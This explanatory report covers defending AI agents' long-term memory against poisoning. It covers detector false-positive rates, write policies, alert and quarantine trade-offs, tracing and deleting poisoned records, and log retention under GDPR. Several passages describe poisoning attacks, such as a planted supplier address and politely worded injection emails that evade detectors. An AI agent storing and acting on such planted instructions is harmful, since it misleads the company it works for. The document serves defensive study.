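### Why harmless memories resemble attacks

Many useful memories are standing instructions. "Always copy Dana on orders above £10,000" is a preference if it came from a manager but may be an attack if it came from a stranger. Agents also have to learn from messages that other people send. *When Agents Remember Too Much* simulates a working week in which one message from a facilities team moves a daily meeting to another room and another message moves a client's demonstration to a new date. One of the paper's attack emails says that a new colleague handles records and should receive a client's proposals. All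 three messages tell the agent to do something differently from now on.

When that attack email and others like it gave direct orders, a ChatGPT model looking for prompt injection detected 85% of them. It detected only 6% when the emails used polite, descriptive language. Instructing the model to flag polite requests too would catch more attacks but also flag a lot of ordinary office email.

A record's source helps, but it can't settle the question. The study's middle-strength policy has a language model score each candidate memory and then calculates:

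vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

An instruction has a type score of 1.0 and contact information 0.1. The user's own statement has an origin score of 1.0 and an untrusted email 0.2. The policy rejects a memory whose vulnerability is 0.6 or more. A courier's genuine instruction to book collections before noon, arriving by untrusted email, would score 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the agent couldn't save it. If the judge treats the Northgate web page like an untrusted email, the false address would score 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and pass easily. (A separate test of usefulness could still reject it, though probably not if the judge considered a payment contact essential.)

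Excluding everything from outside can make memory useless. Karunanidhi tested a rule that ranks memories by relevance and by trust in their source. At the stronger of two settings, an untrusted record lost 0.245 points, while perfect relevance added only 0.45. This penalty helped when untrusted records contained little that the agent needed. In a separate test with no poisoned records, the answers came from untrusted sources. The ranking excluded every record containing an answer for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. A purchasing agent gets most of its facts from suppliers' emails and websites, so such a rule could exclude much of what it needs.

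### Measured false positives

Published false-positive rates vary enormously with the text. *InjecGuard* (2024) used the term "over-defence" for detectors that flag harmless sentences because they contain words common in attacks, such as "ignore". Its test set, NotInject, consists entirely of such sentences. Karunanidhi ran several detectors on NotInject and on 750 harmless entries written to resemble an agent's memory:

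| Detector | NotInject | Memory-like entries |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 42.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 6.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 3.5% | 0% |

At a false-alarm rate of 4.0%, ProtectAI's detector would raise about 1,440 false alarms a day in the invented company. The results of zero false alarms are encouraging, but 750 samples are too few to establish a rate as low as 0.009%. By the calculation used for OWASP's 15 harmless samples, establishing that rate would take about 33,000 harmless records with no false alarms.

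False alarms generally increase with the number of trigger words in a text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite, a safety model, wrongly flagged 1.8% of NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. The study's own model flagged none of these sentences.

Some detectors raise many more false alarms on the text an agent receives from its tools than on ordinary prose. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attack present. Liu then counted how many of the harmless outputs, such as calendar entries and customer records, each of 15 detectors flagged. An AgentDojo task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of its outputs.

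| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password update. In Dash and colleagues' tests on memory poisoning, the same detector had wrongly flagged only 0.3% of harmless texts. A company therefore can't apply a false-positive rate measured on one kind of text to another. False alarms affected a larger share of tasks than of single outputs because each task here had three or four outputs on average, and one false alarm was enough to stop it.

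Formatting caused some of these errors. In a related test, removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in detection. A team could try removing field names from memory records before buying another detector.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar gap in detectors they trained themselves. Their best one had an F1 score above 0.98 on text like its training data, but it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts about security and related subjects. Two of their detectors also flagged about a quarter of harmless legal texts, which suggests that false alarms could be a problem for an office that handles contracts. These are stress tests, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use.

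Some projects publish tests of their own tools, and these results deserve extra caution. CloneGuard's *Evaluation Results* reports that its scanner blocked 3.8% of 234 harmless samples and raised a warning on another 18.4%. On 144 tool results from an independent source, the scanner caught every attack but flagged 43% of the harmless results. The project attributes these false alarms to unfamiliar kinds of harmless content.

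CloneGuard also tested rules about sequences of actions on 208,127 real coding-agent sessions. One rule misfired in only five sessions (0.0024%), so a narrow rule can have a very low false-positive rate. But the project gives no detection rate for that rule, and another misfired in 15.8% of sessions. A rule that matches normal work will misfire often. For example, the retrieval signal in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) flags every harmless session in which the agent looks something up in memory before sending an email.

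### Why a stricter threshold is no easy fix

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more attacks through. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured this trade-off for a probe on Llama 3.1 8B. The probe detected 94.5% of attacks on agents when it was allowed to flag 4.4% of harmless text, but only 24.3% when it was allowed to flag 0.4%. Even the lower false-alarm rate is more than 40 times the rate needed in the invented company.

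In Shire and Kim's tests, no detector reached an F1 score of 0.95 at any threshold that flagged at most 10% of the harmless prompts. Many of the false alarms had high scores. In one run, their best detector scored 32% of the harmless prompts in the full stress set at 0.9 or higher, out of a maximum of 1. A higher threshold can remove borderline mistakes, but these prompts scored as high as real attacks.

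The choice of detector matters more. When Liu set each threshold to allow 1% false positives on the test data, PIGuard detected 2.1% of AgentDojo's attacks and Horizon-Labs' detector detected 82.2%. Horizon-Labs had trained its detector on text that resembles tool output.

### Security gained and usefulness lost

*When Agents Remember Too Much*, published in July 2026, measured the benefits and drawbacks of a memory defence. The researchers attacked five memory systems, each running on four models, through emails and calendar invitations. Without a defence, about 98% of the false memories got into storage, and the attack changed the agent's later behaviour about 60% of the time.

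The strictest write policy, which uses two judges, cut the share of polite attacks stored to an average of 15% across GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, it still let in 77%. Adding a check at retrieval cut the full attack's success rate to below 12% on the three larger models and to 20% on Llama.

To measure the effect on normal use, the researchers gave the agents 32 harmless emails and calendar events from the simulated week, then asked them to recall facts and carry out tasks. On A-Mem, the memory system the researchers describe in most detail, the F1 score for the agents' answers typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04 with the strictest policy or the retrieval check. The score fell more with Llama because it rejected legitimate memories even under the loosest policy. ExpeL, which stores past actions instead of facts, also seemed to perform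 worse as the policies became stricter.

This is one of the better results for a memory defence, but it doesn't show that the defence would rarely reject legitimate records in a real office. The researchers measured answer quality, which can stay high even if the defence rejects many records that the test questions don't need. Even if it had rejected none of the 32 events, its false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. The attackers also didn't know about the defence or adapt to it.

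Bhowmik found that a judge that checked retrieved memories dropped relevant ones without a detectable effect on accuracy. Of 50 dropped memories that an annotator examined, 26 were relevant to the question, but only three of those losses turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

### What an error costs under each response

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next:

| Response | If the record is harmless | If the record is poisoned |
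|---|---|---|
| Alert | An analyst loses a few minutes | The agent can use it until someone acts |
| User confirmation | A user has to answer a question | The user may approve it |
| Quarantine | The agent can't use it until someone releases it | The agent can't use it unless someone releases it |
| Block | The agent never learns it | The agent never learns it |

Alerting disrupts the agent's work the least, but analysts soon run out of time to review the alerts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) notes that acting on every alert is expensive when attacks are rare, while ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. It proposes policies for how long to wait before responding. Waiting suits memory well because a stored record can go some time without having any effect, as the Northgate record did for three weeks. A team could wait to review a flagged record until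 a request is about to retrieve it, though this would delay some requests.

Asking users to confirm flagged records spreads the review work across employees. If the invented company has 500 employees and 363 alerts a day, each employee would get less than one question a day on average. But only about one question in 112 would concern a poisoned record, so a typical employee would see one roughly every five months, and by then many would probably be approving everything.

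Quarantining a dangerous record is safer than sending an alert about it, and someone can release a harmless record quarantined by mistake. Until they do, the agent may rely on outdated information, such as a supplier's old delivery times. Blocking a harmless record has the same effect permanently, and often nobody notices. Bhowmik cites a test on AgentDojo in which a detector's false positives cut the share of harmless tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

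In the invented company, blocking would discard 111 harmless records for every poisoned one it stopped. Blocking is worthwhile only if a poisoned record does more than 111 times as much harm as losing a harmless one. That could easily be true of bank details, which a clerk can look up again in the supplier database, but it is unlikely to be true of someone's preferred meeting times.

A company can also improve precision by scanning fewer records. Suppose only 1,000 of the daily writes concern payments or logins, and all the poisoned records are among them. The same scanner would then raise about three correct alerts and ten false ones, a precision of about 25%. An attacker could still poison other records, so this works best when the most serious harm is confined to a few categories.

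### Why a second detector may add little

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms most when they rarely flag the same harmless records. If both had the rates in the example and made their mistakes independently, together they would detect 81% of poisoned records and wrongly flag 0.01% of harmless ones. The company would get about three correct alerts and four false ones a day. But if the second detector also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, the company would get 180 false alerts a day, and precision would be 1.6%.

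Detectors often make the same mistakes. ProtectAI v2 and LLM Guard had the same false-positive rates on all three of Karunanidhi's harmless test sets and almost the same detection rates, so they probably use the same underlying model. Liu found that InjecGuard and PIGuard gave identical scores to every input. Detectors that use different methods can also react to the same words. Shire and Kim's keyword rules caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 22.9% of the harmless prompts in their stress set. Their trained detectors also often flagged the harmless prompts in that set.

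Raising an alert when either detector fires catches more attacks, but if the detectors make mistakes independently, it would nearly double the false alarms in the example, to about 716 a day.

Detectors that use different evidence should make fewer of the same mistakes. A company could combine a judge that reads the record with one check on the record's source and another on whether the agent is about to make a payment. All three could still flag a supplier's genuine change of bank details, because it contradicts an existing record, comes from outside the company and affects a payment.

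## What happens after a record is flagged, and how long must logs be kept?

When a security team flags a memory record, the team has to trace where the record came from and what it affected, then remove it and anything the agent derived from it. This work depends on logs that the company may already have deleted. Keeping logs longer makes investigations easier, but the logs can become a second store of the sensitive data in memory.

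### Tracing one record

Suppose Northgate reports the missing payment on 2 April, and the team traces the attacker's address to record 4471. The team quarantines the record and saves a copy as evidence. With complete logs, the rest of the investigation has four steps:

1. Look up the event that created record 4471. It identifies the first clerk's session on 2 March and the Northgate contact page.
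2. Find every session that read the record. There may be others besides the one on 23 March.
3. Search the mail and payment logs for those sessions. This turns up the email to the attacker, the payment, and any similar messages.
4. Follow the parent links to every record derived from 4471.

The team should also search other agents' memories for the address itself, because another agent may have read the same page and stored the address with no link to record 4471.

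An agent that read the record didn't necessarily act on it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that influenced it. A log of reads doesn't establish either support or influence, but investigators can test for influence by running the request again without the record. If nobody logged the reads, a method like *MemAudit* (2026) may help. It starts from harmful behaviour someone has already noticed, then ranks stored records by their causal effect on that behaviour and by how structurally unusual they are. Removing the suspicious records substantially reduced attack success on two types of agent.

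An attacker who can edit the logs can hide all of this. Wang and colleagues found few reports of tamper-evident logs among the systems they reviewed, so a team should send memory events promptly to a SIEM that the agent can't modify.

### Copies that survive deletion

*MemoryDojo* measured how often undetected poison spreads into new records. Each time an agent retrieved poison, the researchers checked whether it came from the original record, a later copy or both. With a basic attack, 18% to 40% of these retrievals included a later copy, depending on the memory system. With attacks optimised for each system, the range was 37% to 63%. Deleting only the originals at the end would have left those copies in place.

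Sensitive data spreads in the same way. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a language model write memories from the conversations. They then deleted the original messages and gave a simulated attacker all the system's files. The attacker recovered 70 of the 71 secrets. Encrypting each record with its own key and destroying the deleted messages' keys still left 67 recoverable, because the model's memories had different keys.

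Memory searches miss some copies, such as those in backups and in deleted database rows that haven't been overwritten. When Ameur and colleagues deleted three memories containing secrets from Mem0, all three secrets remained in its files. Mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a separate history table.

An attacker may be able to get a deleted secret by asking the agent, without access to the files. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) deleted the record that contained a secret and then asked the agent for it in one direct question. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the secret in 68% of cases in one test set and 64% in another. Agents that had never received the secret never produced it. This isn't surprising, because the surviving summaries repeated the deleted text word for word.

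In a second test, memory held the three parts of each secret in separate records, along with a rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed the secret in 62% to 99% of cases, although a scanner searching memory for the whole secret would have found nothing.

A wrong answer from the agent is therefore weak evidence that the data is gone. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that data can survive even when ordinary searches no longer return it. Saleh and colleagues also found that a scoring error could hide a leak. In one test, Mistral's official score was zero, but 77 of its 104 raw replies contained the secret in a field that the scoring program didn't read.

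### Quarantine, deletion and rollback

Quarantining a flagged record preserves the evidence but also withholds any correct information in the record. The quarantine has to cover derived records too, or agents will keep using them. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems after someone deleted or corrected a source, or a tool changed. None of the systems was designed to trace derived records, and they left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected records in use.

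Zhao and colleagues' own method first withdraws every affected record, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources. After a deletion, it rebuilt only 22.4% of the candidates in one benchmark and 5.1% in another. When it received a corrected source instead, the figures rose to 45.1% and 33.1%. The purchasing office should therefore give the agent Northgate's real address instead of only removing the false one. All these results assume a complete record of which sources each memory came from.

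Deletion removes the content but also destroys evidence, so the team should finish its investigation first. It then has to decide how many derived records to delete. The safest rule treats everything the model could see when it wrote a record as a parent of that record. If a person asks to delete a share *p* of all messages, chosen at random, and a record has *f* messages behind it, the chance that the record has to go is about:

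1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*

For *p* = 1%, this is about 4% when *f* is 4 and 63% when *f* is 100. Ameur and colleagues measured almost the same pattern. Deleting 1% of messages removed 3.8% of derived memories when the model wrote memories from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries.

These losses aren't always permanent. In the session-summary test, the F1 score for the agent's answers fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after the deletion and returned to 27.9 once the model rewrote the affected summaries from the remaining messages. Rewriting the summaries for 169 sessions took 19 minutes on one graphics processor.

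A less drastic rule keeps a fact if another source supports it. *Stashbird* (2026) does this, and withholds affected summaries until the software regenerates them. The rule works well for privacy requests about facts that nobody else mentioned. It is riskier for poisoning, because an attacker could have given the false address a second source by putting it on two web pages.

Rolling back to a snapshot removes the copies too, if the snapshot was taken before the attack. It also discards every harmless record written since the snapshot. For the invented company with 36,000 memory writes a day, going back a month would discard about 1.1 million records. The team could replay the harmless writes only if it had kept their full text. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a record compressed by a model can't serve as the recovery point, so snapshots should include the original material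 as well as summaries. A rollback can also restore personal data that the company erased on request after the snapshot, and the company would have to erase it again.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, calls rollback the rarest capability in the lifecycle of an agent's stored information. Even a successful rollback doesn't undo emails or payments the agent has already sent. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that a team can judge whether recovery is complete only against the derived records it has found.

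### Tests of recovery from poisoning

Deleting poisoned records usually works when the team knows exactly which ones they are. In a further test on the *MemPoison* benchmark, the researchers deleted the known poisoned records from storage and reran retrieval. Over 90% of corrupted answers became clean at all three attack levels.

Recovery is much less reliable when the agent has to find the poison itself. *MemSecBench* gave poisoned agents a general clean-up request that didn't identify the false memory. It tested 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model on 310 cases. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3% of successfully poisoned cases, but kept all the required harmless memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. In most of the failures, the agent dealt with the poison but lost some required memories, which a test that measured only removal would have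 missed.

With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, OpenClaw repaired 93.3% of poisoned cases without losing a required memory, while HERMES repaired 24.0%. A company therefore can't assume that a clean-up procedure tested on one agent will work on another.

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared seven recovery procedures on a memory store with 30 poisoned records. Each procedure's score combined the share of poison removed, the share of useful memory kept and whether the poison came back. Doing nothing and deleting everything both scored 0. The best procedure, which deleted records from untrusted sources, scored 0.64. The content detectors in OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored 0.036.

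No automatic procedure short of wiping memory could remove poison embedded in an otherwise genuine record from a trusted source. Munirathinam's recovery tool quarantines such records for a person to review. A purchasing agent needs too many facts from outside suppliers for that procedure, so it would be better to delete everything that came from a single web page or session, which requires more detailed provenance than a trust label. Munirathinam also built the benchmark and the winning system, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

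### Why a 30-day log can be too short

Suppose the Northgate invoice had arrived on 16 April, 45 days after the agent stored the false address:

| Day | Date | Event | What a 30-day log holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 March | The agent stores the address | The write |
| 30 | 1 April | The write event expires | Nothing about the record |
| 45 | 16 April | The agent uses the address | The read and the email |
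| 75 | 16 May | The read event expires | Nothing about the record |

An investigator on day 50 could see that the agent had read record 4471 but not which web page the record came from. By day 80, the log would contain neither event. Searches in Microsoft Defender have the same 30-day limit.

To trace an attack like this, a company needs to keep logs for at least as long as it takes for the memory to be used after it is written, for someone to notice the harm, and for the company to investigate it. If these took 45, 35 and 10 days in turn, the minimum would be 90 days. But many agents keep memories indefinitely, so any fixed period will be too short for some records.

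One solution is to keep each write event for as long as the record or anything derived from it exists, and for a period afterward in case harm is noticed late. Read events can expire on a fixed schedule. Another solution is to give memories an expiry date. If the agent deletes unconfirmed supplier contacts after 60 days, the company knows how far back its logs need to go, provided summaries made from those contacts expire too.

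Storing provenance with the record also helps. The event log in *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) moves through stages that end at 48 hours, 14 days and 30 days, after which only aggregate statistics remain. Each memory keeps its own history of changes, with times and agent IDs. On day 45, an investigator could still see which agent created the record and through which type of connection. Those fields wouldn't identify Northgate's web page, so a company would need to add the source address.

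Microsoft advises keeping enough history to investigate incidents and roll back memory, but doesn't recommend a specific number of days. It also warns that companies have to balance log retention against privacy and data minimisation.

### Erasure requests and permanent histories

Suppose Priya learns that the agent stored a note about the renal unit and asks the company to erase it. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" in certain circumstances. Exceptions include data the company needs to meet a legal obligation or handle legal claims. The GDPR sets no standard retention period for security logs, but companies may not keep personal data longer than they need it for its purpose.

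Deleting the note from memory doesn't erase the copy in a log that records full memory text. Memory systems that keep a permanent history have the same problem by design. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a memory system that keeps every old version for auditing and only excludes outdated ones from normal retrieval. That history is useful to an investigator but bad for Priya, because the note would still be stored.

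Products handle this conflict differently. By default, memorywire hides a deleted record and preserves the audit trail, but it also has a separate "hard delete" for GDPR requests. SuperLocalMemory advertises support for Article 17, but the command it describes clears what the system has learned about a user's behaviour, not stored memories, so it would not remove Priya's note. Microsoft applies the same retention rules to Copilot's memories as to email, and lets administrators search for and remove them through eDiscovery. A buyer should check whether a product's delete function also reaches summaries, logs and backups.

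Encryption can make old copies unreadable without editing the history. Ameur and colleagues' system works in three steps:

1. It gives each original message its own key.
2. It computes the key for a derived record from the keys of everything the model saw when writing it.
3. To erase a message, it destroys the information needed to compute that message's key. Nobody can then compute the keys of the records derived from it, even for copies in old backups.

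An attacker with every file and the current keys recovered none of the 71 secrets. Record IDs, parent links and creation times remain readable, so a team could still trace which records came from which. The method can't erase text that someone had already copied elsewhere. It also erases harmless records that the model wrote while the message was in its context. In a test with Mem0, only 3 of 130 memories survived.

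### What to keep in the log

A company doesn't have to choose between logging everything and logging nothing. The first three options below also include provenance fields.

| The log keeps | Questions the team can still answer | Questions it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | What did the record say? Which others mention a change of bank details, in any wording? | None about the logged text |
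| Redacted text | What was the record about? Which others discuss payment contacts? | Which address did it contain? |
| Keyed hash of the text | Did the agent store this exact sentence? Did the text change between write and read? | What did it say? Which records say the same thing in other words? |
| Provenance fields alone | Where did it come from, who read it, and which records came from it? | What did it say, and did its text change? |

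Redaction can remove the evidence an investigator needs most. A tool that treats email addresses as personal data would remove the false Northgate address from the log. The company can instead replace each address with a keyed hash, so that an investigator who already knows the address can still search for it. Redaction can also miss sensitive data, and Priya's note stays in the log if the detector doesn't recognise "renal unit" as health information.

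Saleh and colleagues used a keyed-hash filter to stop an agent from saving a deleted secret again, but changing the secret's case or spacing would have defeated it. The filter also did not affect copies already in memory. Logging an embedding would allow searches by meaning, but attackers can often recover text from embeddings, so the log would be nearly as sensitive as one containing the full text.

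*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests shorter retention and logging references to content that the company stores separately. For agent memory, the company could keep provenance fields for as long as a record or its copies exist, and keep the full text for perhaps 90 days in a store with tighter access. Erasing Priya's note from that store would leave the log with only a reference to the missing text.

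Provenance fields and keyed hashes can still be personal data under the GDPR if someone can link them to a person. An entry showing that an agent stored something from Priya's email to her manager reveals less than the note, but the company still has to decide when to delete the entry.
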